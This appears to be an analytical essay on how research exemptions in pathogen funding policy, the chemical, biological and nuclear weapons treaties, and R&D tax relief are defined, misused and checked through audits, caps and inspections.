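In 2016 NIH staff told EcoHealth that some of its planned experiments, which combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, appeared to fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth argued that they did not, and NIH agreed. NIH later decided that the work did not need P3CO review either. Its officials told GAO this was because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect humans, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens, and because NIH did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more transmissible or more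 virulent in people.

Scientists and politicians still disagree about whether the pause should have covered the work. The Congressional Research Service reports one argument against covering it, that the experiments did not enhance transmissibility because the original virus could already infect human cells. This argument seems to conflict with NIH's first reason for skipping P3CO review, although both can be true because a virus that infects cells in a dish may not infect a person. Together they show how much the classification depended on the choice of evidence.

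#### The reporting condition

NIH did recognise a risk. After EcoHealth's second annual report described the new hybrid viruses, NIH added a condition to the next year's award. EcoHealth had to stop the work and tell NIH if a hybrid grew faster than the original virus by more than a set amount. Letters released later show that EcoHealth had proposed this rule itself.

Such a condition is a sensible response to uncertainty because it replaces a forecast with a measurement. But NIH relied on the grant holder to report the measurement, which in turn relied on a laboratory in another country.

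#### What the inspector general found

A January 2023 audit of the grant by the health department's inspector general found that NIH had not effectively monitored EcoHealth or acted in time on its failures to comply. NIH established that one experiment had produced growth above the threshold only from a progress report that EcoHealth filed late, and it had not followed up on the missing report until almost two years after the due date. EcoHealth could not obtain scientific records from the Wuhan institute when NIH asked for them. EcoHealth had also charged about $89,000 in costs that the rules did not allow.

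The inspector general concluded that NIH had missed chances to oversee the research better, but did not overrule its decision against P3CO review, noting that the agency had used its discretion. *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023) discussed the inspector general's report alongside GAO's report of the same month, since both found federal oversight deficient.

EcoHealth said that it had already reported the relevant result in 2018 and that NIH had raised no objection. The department rejected this defense and, in January 2025, barred EcoHealth and its former president from federal funding for five years, citing failures to report on time and to supervise the work in Wuhan.

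The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed, and none of this settles it. NIH could have misclassified the grant even if the pandemic began at an animal market, and a laboratory accident could have happened in work unrelated to the grant.

#### A gap in the rule or abuse of it

P3CO left a gap by covering only pathogens already likely to spread among people. EcoHealth wanted to find out whether little-known bat viruses could threaten people at all, so NIH would have needed the results of the research to classify it correctly. Such a rule makes it easier to exempt research on a virus when less is known about it.

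The evidence of abuse, as the European Court of Justice defined it in the starch case, is weaker. EcoHealth argued for the reading of the rule that suited it, but it described the experiments to NIH, and NIH agreed. The inspector general did not find that EcoHealth had disguised the work. The late report and missing records breached the grant's terms, which is serious misconduct but different from relabelling the work.

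NIH's part is harder to judge. An agency that has already chosen a project has reasons to keep it out of a slow review that might stop it. The record does not show that these reasons influenced the decision. But the process had a design flaw even if every official acted honestly, because outsiders had no way to check.

### From exclusions to a ban

In January 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, circulated 13 draft recommendations, which it finalized in March. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023) lists the main ones. The board wanted clearer definitions, monitoring throughout a project instead of only at the start, and oversight of privately funded research. It also proposed ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine development, so that officials would judge such work by its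 likely result.

The Biden administration adopted part of this in a May 2024 policy. Researchers and their institutions would first identify risky work, and the funding agency and its department would then review the most dangerous category. The new definition covered a pathogen that scientists had made dangerous, whatever they had started with. Under that definition, NIH could not have relied on its argument that the bat viruses were not known to infect people, but it could still have argued that it did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous.

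The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries without adequate oversight. They had to suspend other research of this type until the new policy was in place. NIH put this into effect in June 2025 and, according to a notice from the University of Maine, required all its grant holders to review their ongoing work.

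The replacement took more than 14 months instead of 120 days. By December 2025, the health department had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations to define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about its reviews.

### The July 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the 2024 policy and its predecessors. Where P3CO required a review, the new policy forbids federal funding altogether for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must aim at one of seven outcomes, achieve it or carry a substantial risk of achieving it:

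- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
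- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak or heavy losses to farming. The policy has no list of pathogens and covers any microorganism or toxin that can harm a living thing.

If research could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to such consequences, an agency may fund it only after a new independent body reviews it and checks that it does not fall into the banned category. The body will include experts in biology, medicine, security, ethics and law enforcement who have no conflicts of interest. It should normally finish each review within 90 days and must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. ASPR says a federally funded research centre will run the body to protect its independence. But the funding agencies set it up, and it can only make recommendations to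 them.

#### What remains exempt

The policy has no blanket exclusion for surveillance or vaccine work, but it states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures against biological attack. A footnote to the definition of the banned research adds that officials should weigh the possible benefit of countermeasures against the possible harm. This in effect moves the exemption into the definition. A researcher could argue that a useful experiment isn't "dangerous" in the policy's sense, and the policy gives no method for weighing benefit against harm.

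Purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, also falls outside the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a federally funded team plans to make such an agent in a laboratory. A White House group will monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence.

Agency heads can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, in a declared health or farming emergency or when the research is critical to national security. They may do so only if the potential benefits exceed the risks, and the request does not itself lift the ban.

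#### Who checks a "no"

The researcher still classifies the work first and must attest to the result in writing. A designated official at the institution then certifies the application. The important change is what happens when the answer is no.

| Policy | Who classifies first | Who can catch a wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|
| P3CO, 2017 | Funding agency | Nobody outside the funding agency as a matter of routine |
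| 2024 policy | Researcher and institution | Funding agency |
| 2026 policy | Researcher and institution | Funding agency, then the independent body by random audit |

Some self-classification is unavoidable, because the researcher knows the experiment best and no central body could study every biology proposal closely. It becomes a design fault when nobody else checks the negative attestations. Under the 2026 policy, funding agencies must examine the attestations for proposals they are considering and look for risky work that researchers have missed. The independent body may also audit up to 25% of all negative attestations each year.

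The 25% figure is a maximum, and the body could lawfully audit none. If it audited the full 25% and recognised two in three of the false answers it checked, it would catch about 17% of all false answers, just under the 18% needed to deter the company in the earlier example. The actual penalties may be much larger than in that example, and a lower rate would then be enough.

An institution or researcher who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Funding agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording supports claims under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. A laboratory worker who knows an attestation is false therefore has a financial reason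 to report it, which could raise the chance of detection more than random audits do.

The policy also covers unexpected results. If work may have crossed into the banned category, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours. This rule is stricter than EcoHealth's condition, but it still depends on the researcher to notice and report the result. The Wuhan work would be ineligible for funding anyway, because the policy bars funding for any research in countries of concern.

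### The cost of a broad definition

Scientists who want tighter rules are among the policy's critics. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, has long argued for stricter control of high-risk pathogen research. He thinks it is very uncertain how the policy will work in practice and that it could be too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

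Gronvall's claim about motive is hard to test, but the policy's text supports Lipsitch's concern. The policy defines "potential" as an outcome that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", which partly meets the standard GAO had wanted for "reasonably anticipated". But it does not define the "substantial risk" that separates banned research from research that needs review, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the same experiment is banned or only needs review.

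The penalties make this vagueness more harmful. A researcher can lose funding for failing to recognise dangerous work, as well as for lying about it, and an agency may treat one scientist's violation as the institution's. For a university that receives $200 million a year in federal life-science funding, a five-year exclusion would cost $1 billion. If a $500,000 project carried a one in a thousand chance of that penalty, the expected loss would be $1 million, and the university would do better financially to drop the project. It might do so even if the work were safe and the review body would have approved it.

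The suspensions since 2025 give some idea of what a broad definition covers. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects remain suspended, ten times as many as the P3CO group ever reviewed. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. A few of the 40 may deserve a ban, but tuberculosis is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic, so the definition probably stopped a good deal of research that did not worry its drafters.

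The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to fund, whatever safeguards the laboratory promises. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that can endanger American lives. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as one clear standard in place of several subjective ones.

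The first of these arguments is stronger than the second. An accident with an enhanced virus could harm people everywhere, and the benefits of creating one are in doubt. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report, seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. If the benefits are that uncertain, we may lose little by banning the most dangerous experiments. The claim that the policy is clear is less convincing, because the policy relies on undefined degrees of risk.

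Agency guidance could fix much of this, for instance by giving worked examples of banned, reviewable and ordinary research. The policy sets inconsistent deadlines for the guidance. One passage gives agencies 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180, which run until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the suspensions continue until the guidance and the review body are both in place. Each missed deadline therefore keeps the 40 projects stopped, as a refusal would.

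### Research without federal money

These policies all work mainly through funding, so they have little effect on a company that takes no federal money. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States is done in the private sector. Nobody knows how much of that research involves enhancing dangerous pathogens. White House officials could not tell GAO, and the government may not know that a private laboratory exists unless the laboratory registers to hold a listed agent.

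The 2026 policy narrows the gap for institutions that receive some federal life-science funding. They must check all their life-science research and report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work funded by other sources. They may still do this work, because the ban covers only federal funding. The policy only encourages institutions with no federal funding to adopt similar controls. It warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal money later, which gives little incentive to a company that does not plan to apply.

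A funding ban could also push risky work to private sponsors or to countries with looser rules, where American officials would see less of it. The policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping such research everywhere in the United States would take new legislation, and they have left the options to a working group. A law that applied to the experiment, whoever paid for it, would close the gap. The Select Agent Program already works this way for the pathogens on its list.

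## Limiting quantity and inspecting sites: chemical, biological and nuclear treaties

The American pathogen policy relies on experts to judge whether an experiment is too dangerous. The treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons rely more on counting dangerous material. They permit peaceful research, but governments must declare how much of the material they hold, and inspectors check the declarations. The treaty on biological weapons also permits peaceful research but has no inspectors.

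### Tiers in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans chemical weapons but allows toxic chemicals for peaceful uses and for protection against chemical attack. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) explains that the order roughly reflects their relevance to chemical warfare and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 covers the most dangerous, such as the nerve agent sarin.

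The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a state to hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in types and amounts that those purposes justify. In addition to this purpose test, the annex sets a cap of one tonne per state, which applies both to the total held at any time and to the total acquired in a year. With only the annual limit, a state could build up ten tonnes in ten years, and with only the limit on stocks, it could make any amount as long as it never held more than a tonne at once.

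Below the national cap, the rules depend on where the work takes place.

| Place of production | Purpose | Limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Any of the four | The state's one tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No |

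The annex also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors can easily check a vessel's size, and a plant with small vessels cannot make a large stock between visits.

The bottom tier puts little burden on ordinary science. A university chemist who makes a few grams of nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical that doctors have used against cancer, does not have to declare it to the OPCW. The tier excludes protective work, such as testing gas masks, probably because military laboratories do most of it and could more easily use it to hide weapons research.

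An army would gain little by splitting work among undeclared laboratories, because producing a tonne in a year would take more than 10,000 of them, each making just under 100 grams. But the 100-gram limit applies to production, and the OPCW does not count what these laboratories keep. A laboratory that made 99 grams a year for ten years could hold almost a kilogram, which would be useless for a war but could kill many people.

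The cap does little to stop an assassin, who needs only a small quantity. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a small amount of a Novichok nerve agent, from a family that was not then on the schedules. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that members first amended the list in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The convention had always banned Novichoks as weapons, because the ban depends on purpose, but before the amendment a laboratory could make them for research without the Schedule 1 limits or declarations.

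Thresholds are higher for less dangerous chemicals. Under the *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant faces an initial inspection if it makes more than 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 chemical, depending on the chemical's category.

### Checking the accounts

A government must describe a new Schedule 1 facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before it opens. Each year it must forecast production in advance, then report what the facility made, used and stored. For the single small-scale facility it must also report what came in from other sites and what went out. Inspectors can then check the books against the shelves:

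opening stock + production + receipts − consumption − shipments = closing stock

Suppose a facility starts the year with 200 grams, makes 3,000, receives 100, uses 2,500 and ships 300. It should have 500 grams left. If inspectors find 350, the managers have to explain the missing 150.

Consumption is the hardest figure to check, because nobody can weigh a chemical that an experiment has destroyed. A dishonest manager could overstate how much was used and divert the rest. At the 10-kilogram sites, inspectors must therefore also check that the amounts match what the declared purpose requires. The judges in the Antarctic whaling case faced a similar question, but here a cap on quantity limits the damage if the inspectors are wrong.

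When a chemical is shipped between countries, both governments must account for it and notify the OPCW 30 days in advance. The recipient may not pass it on to a third country. The wait was a nuisance for laboratories that needed tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for diagnostic tests. The annex now lets governments give notice as late as the time of transfer for saxitoxin shipments of up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic use.

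### Weapons that nobody declared

According to British guidance, an inspection essentially checks whether a site's declaration is accurate and its activities comply with the treaty. Inspectors can confirm every figure at a declared site without finding out about an undeclared warehouse elsewhere.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW staff kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. President Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

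Members had suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported that they restored those rights in July 2026. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the new authorities had then destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014.

A state research institute, the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, had run Assad's chemical programme. OPCW inspectors visited two of its sites repeatedly but found the munitions only after the government changed. Similarly, Libya declared a stock of mustard agent when it joined the convention in 2004, and after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities declared more that he had hidden.

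Neither government needed to claim these weapons were for research, because it could hide them. A tight research exemption may even make hiding weapons more attractive than relabelling them. The convention allows a member to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but no government demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that does so risks a diplomatic quarrel and may find nothing.

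Even so, by 2023 the regime's members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. The cap also makes some cases easy to judge. If inspectors find two tonnes of sarin, no research plan can justify that amount.

### The biological ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this the general purpose criterion. The criterion's main advantage is breadth, since it covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet.

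But the convention sets no numerical limit, and in practice each government decides what its own research justifies. Members are supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but many don't file them, and nobody inspects the laboratories. The convention's support office has about four staff, while the OPCW has about 500. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, has a veto.

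#### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then broke it on a huge scale. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a secret 1971 edict that set up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes that served as the civilian part of the weapons programme. The Soviet government was already violating the convention's terms when it signed in April 1972.

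Biopreparat was good cover because civilian biotechnology was a believable goal. In 1974 the government issued another edict promoting biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. The institutes employed real scientists, who could plausibly say they were studying disease. In the earlier inequality, m (the cost of making the work look like research) was close to zero.

The absence of inspections also hurt the side that complied. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, but Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and a co-author that security officers had assured them it continued. When Soviet officials toured a former American weapons site in 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial. American disinformation made matters worse by falsely suggesting that the United States had a secret programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*,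 the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the pair's book, quotes them calling the disinformation "a horrendous mistake".

#### The trilateral visits

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. British and American experts visited four institutes in January 1991. Their hosts kept them out of some laboratories on the pretext of quarantine, and said that chambers for testing the spread of germs through the air were equipment for farming projects.

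President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and that September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open biological sites to one another. Their joint statement, reproduced by FAS, called for experts to look for equipment or "excess capacity inconsistent with their stated purpose". This is a sensible way to inspect biological sites, because a vaccine institute has no obvious need for equipment for filling bombs. British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a British parliamentary answer in Hansard.

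At three of the four, the visitors saw signs of past weapons work, including large production plants in hardened buildings and space for filling lines. But they could not establish whether the work had stopped everywhere, for several reasons:

- The agreement opened non-military sites, and Russia never let the visitors into its military laboratories.
- Each round covered only four sites. Russian officials treated neighbouring institutes as separate sites, so the visitors would have had to give up another site to see one next door.
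- Russia insisted on return visits. Its inspection of two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer turned much of the American industry against inspections.
- The three governments could exchange findings only in confidence, as a British minister told Parliament in 1994 (Hansard (1994)), which limited public pressure on Russia.

The process ended in 1996, when an American official did not answer a Russian letter. Russian officials have since denied that the Soviet programme was offensive, and Zilinskas and his co-author think parts of it may survive.

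#### Why the convention has no inspectors

The simplest reason the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lacks inspections is that the Soviet Union refused them on its territory. Later objections concern biology. A chemical stock stays the same size or shrinks, but living agents multiply. With unlimited food and space, a culture that doubled every hour would grow from a gram to a tonne in 20 hours. Real growth is much slower and needs equipment, but a laboratory could keep a small sample within any cap and expand it later. Finding the equipment wouldn't prove a violation, since vaccine makers use fermenters too.

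Governments and companies also have secrets to protect from inspectors. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection protocol, but in 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the negotiating format, as Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) recount in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*. American officials argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and trade secrets. That September, the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant from commercial parts to learn how easily someone else could do it. Officials said the purpose was defensive, but an inspector might have struggled to confirm that.

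The fact that pathogens multiply is a good argument against capping their quantity, but a weaker one against inspection. UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s instead counted growth medium, the food on which laboratories grow bacteria. They learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for some 17 tonnes. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The inspectors had unusually strong powers because Iraq had lost a war, so ordinary treaty inspectors might not have obtained the records.

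#### The talks in 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed verification for more than thirty years. In 1991 they set up a group of experts to find ways to detect agents whose type or quantity was not justified. The group first met in 1992, and its mandate is in the United Nations digital library. The current talks began after a 2022 conference, and their decisions require consensus.

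CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft text, at least provisionally, by late August, though no passage counts as agreed until the whole text is. Under the draft, a review conference in 2027 would set up another working group to discuss compliance and verification, but the draft would not create an inspectorate.

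Even that step has been difficult. In February the United States wanted the new group to focus on the bans on having biological weapons, while others wanted it to cover every duty in the treaty, including the sharing of technology. In August American delegates questioned wording on "legally-binding" measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). It also names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. By the end of that week in August, delegates had settled most of the verification text, but NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export restrictions as still deeply contested.

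The last five days of talks are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's meeting page, *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. The Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference warned in August that the whole process could implode without a deal.

In September 2025, President Trump proposed a different solution, an AI verification system that everyone could trust. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged members to use the political opening instead of dwelling on the details. The details also matter, because software can analyse only the data it gets, and governments would still have to decide what their laboratories must disclose.

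Although the convention has no inspectors, CBW Events points out that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. That record suggests that a ban without inspections can still discourage governments that have little use for the weapons, though this one did not restrain the Soviet Union, which thought it had a use for them.

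### A research reactor and India's 1974 test

Nuclear material is much easier to count than germs, but this helps only if inspectors are able to count it. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but Canada did not obtain a right to inspect it.

A reactor that runs on natural uranium also makes plutonium. India built a plant to separate it, and on 18 May 1974 used plutonium from the CIRUS reactor to explode a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise.

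That claim was more plausible at the time than it sounds now. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had refused to join, provided for sharing the benefits of such explosions. But the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned Indira Gandhi in 1971 that Canada would not accept this use of its reactor. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian team, acknowledged that the device was a bomb.

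Canada had relied on an undefined purpose test that the user applied to itself. After the explosion it cut off nuclear co-operation. The main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In guidelines published in 1978, they closed several of the gaps that India had used:

- The buyer must promise not to make any nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose.
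- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, must be able to inspect what the supplier sells.
- The buyer needs the supplier's consent to pass on sensitive items.
- Suppliers should show restraint in selling plants that separate plutonium or enrich uranium.

The first of these replaced a dispute about motives with a question of fact, since an explosion is easy to detect. In 1992 suppliers began generally requiring a buyer to accept inspection of all its nuclear material, wherever it came from. The controls slowed India's civilian nuclear industry but did not stop its weapons programme, and India tested again in 1998. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the 1992 condition, partly for commercial and strategic reasons, so a country that waits long enough may escape the penalty.

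### When a quantity cap works

A cap has to limit something that rises and falls with the danger. The amount of sarin tracks the danger of a military attack fairly well, because an army needs tonnes, but the amount of a virus is a poor measure of danger. The IAEA's rules show how to adjust a cap when material varies. A state may ask the agency to exempt from inspection up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, with the uranium's weight multiplied by its enrichment. Two kilograms of uranium enriched to 50% would therefore use up the whole allowance, as would one kilogram of plutonium.

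Inspectors must also be able to measure the quantity accurately enough to notice if a dangerous amount is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state would need to make a bomb, though some critics consider this figure too high. A research laboratory with a few hundred grams can account for nearly all of it. A large plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year with a measurement error of 0.5% could be wrong by 40 kilograms, enough for five bombs, so the IAEA has to add seals, cameras and frequent visits. When the dangerous thing is hard to measure, a regulator can cap an input or the equipment instead, as the chemical convention does with reaction vessels and some propose to do with computing power for AI.

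A quantity limit has to apply to the total across all sites, or users will split their work between sites to stay under it. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies its limit to each state's total. It leaves out undeclared laboratories, but these are so small that omitting them barely affects a military total. The rules also have to define what counts as one site, since visitors to Russia found that the institute next door was treated as a separate site.

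Even a well-designed cap can be enforced only on what inspectors can find. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had worked on enriching uranium at a research centre that the IAEA visited regularly. The work was in undeclared buildings, which inspectors had no routine right to enter. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access and lets them sample dust and surfaces. States choose whether to accept the protocol, so those with the most to hide can decline.

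## Auditing research claims: evidence from tax relief

Tax relief for research gives companies money without relaxing any safety rule, so a false claim costs the treasury but exposes nobody to a virus or a nerve agent. It is still worth studying because it has let people measure how often a research label is false and how far checks reduce the problem, which safety regulators mostly have to guess. Economists inferred the answer from patterns in Chinese tax returns, while British officials audited claims chosen at random.

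### China's spending threshold

China's InnoCom programme cuts a company's profit tax to 15% if the government certifies it as high-tech. From 2008 the standard rate was 25%. To qualify, a company had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development: 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for those with sales above 200 million yuan (about $30 million). It also had to employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and pass a special audit.

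A company just below its threshold could gain a lot from a small exaggeration. Suppose it has sales of 300 million yuan, a taxable profit of 30 million and real research spending of 7 million. It needs to spend 9 million on research to reach its 3% threshold. If it reports 2 million of ordinary office costs as research, its yearly tax bill falls by 3 million.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) looked for this behaviour in the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Companies of each size bunched just above their own threshold and not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies, which had their own tax breaks until 2008, bunched at 3% only after that. The tax cut was clearly driving the reported figures. But bunching alone does not prove relabelling, because a company can also reach the threshold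 by doing more research.

Administrative costs help separate the two explanations. Chinese accounting rules treat research as an administrative expense, alongside costs such as office salaries and travel. A company that relabels office costs as research will report lower office costs, while one that does more research has no obvious reason to. At each threshold, administrative costs other than research dropped abruptly. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Reported sales showed no similar change.

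The economists then fitted a model in which each company chooses how much research to do and how much to relabel. They used data on large companies, which do more than 80% of the research. On average, relabelling made up 24.2% of the research that companies reported to qualify for the tax cut, ranging from 4.3% at the 10th percentile to 42.3% at the 90th. Real research also rose, by 16.4% at the median company that responded to the tax cut, so most of these companies were mixed-purpose cases.

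The estimate depends on the model, since nobody audited the individual companies for the study. Some of the drop in office costs may come from honest corrections, because a tax cut gives managers a reason to find research spending they had filed under general costs. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop came from such corrections, most of the model's estimates barely changed.

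Their simulations fit the relabelling inequality, in which a larger benefit makes a false label more attractive. With the threshold at 6%, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. They also found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary tax credit where relabelling is easy. Fewer companies apply when there is a threshold, so inspectors can examine each one more closely.

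### Random checks in Britain

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, grants relief for projects that seek an advance in science or technology. The project must try to resolve an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily settle. Companies apply this purpose test to their own projects when they file a claim. Until April 2024, there was one scheme for small and medium-sized companies and another, the expenditure credit, mainly for large ones.

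HMRC originally estimated that error and fraud accounted for 3.6% of the relief in 2020–21, or £336 million. It then fully audited 500 randomly chosen claims from small and medium-sized companies. As a result, HMRC (2023) raised the estimate to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion. HMRC used a separate method for large businesses.

| Year | Smaller companies' scheme | Expenditure credit | Both | Amount lost |
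|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 3.6% | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% | £493 million |
| 2024–25 (projection) | 11.0% | 3.1% | 5.3% | £442 million |
| 2025–26 (projection) | 11.0% | 4.4% | 5.3% | £475 million |

The later figures come from HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). The last two rows cover the schemes that replaced the old ones in 2024. The total loss since 2020 in BBC News' *Error and fraud in business tax schemes cost £4.1bn* matches HMRC's estimates at the time for the first four years. HMRC's later revisions reduce that total to about £3.7 billion.

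Most of the false claims were probably not deliberate. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) describes the second round of random audits, which covered claims from 2021–22. Inspectors found no qualifying research behind 30% of the claims, and another 21% were too large, but fewer than 10% showed signs of fraud. The British rate of about 25% is not directly comparable with the similar Chinese one, because it includes honest mistakes by small companies, while the Chinese figure is an estimate of relabelling by large ones.

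The audits also found that the problem was worst in hotels and catering, where 91% of the money was claimed wrongly, compared with 15% in manufacturing. It was also worse among companies claiming for the first time, at 64%, compared with 21% for the rest.

Advisers who work for a share of the relief are part of the explanation. HMRC gives the example of a restaurant whose adviser persuades it to claim for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000 and pays the adviser £1,600. A year later it has to repay the full £4,000 with interest. Such an adviser has much more to gain from a false claim than the company that signs it.

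### Why the sample has to be random

HMRC also checks claims that look suspicious. In 2023–24 it checked 9,700 claims, or 17% of those it received, and 77% of the checks led to a correction. That rate exaggerates the problem across all claims, because inspectors had picked claims they already doubted. The corrected claims made up about 7,500 out of 61,000, or 12%, but this share leaves out every false claim that inspectors did not check. In a random sample of claims filed that winter, inspectors found something wrong with 33%. That figure is only a rough guide to all claims, since HMRC had deliberately included extra large ones.

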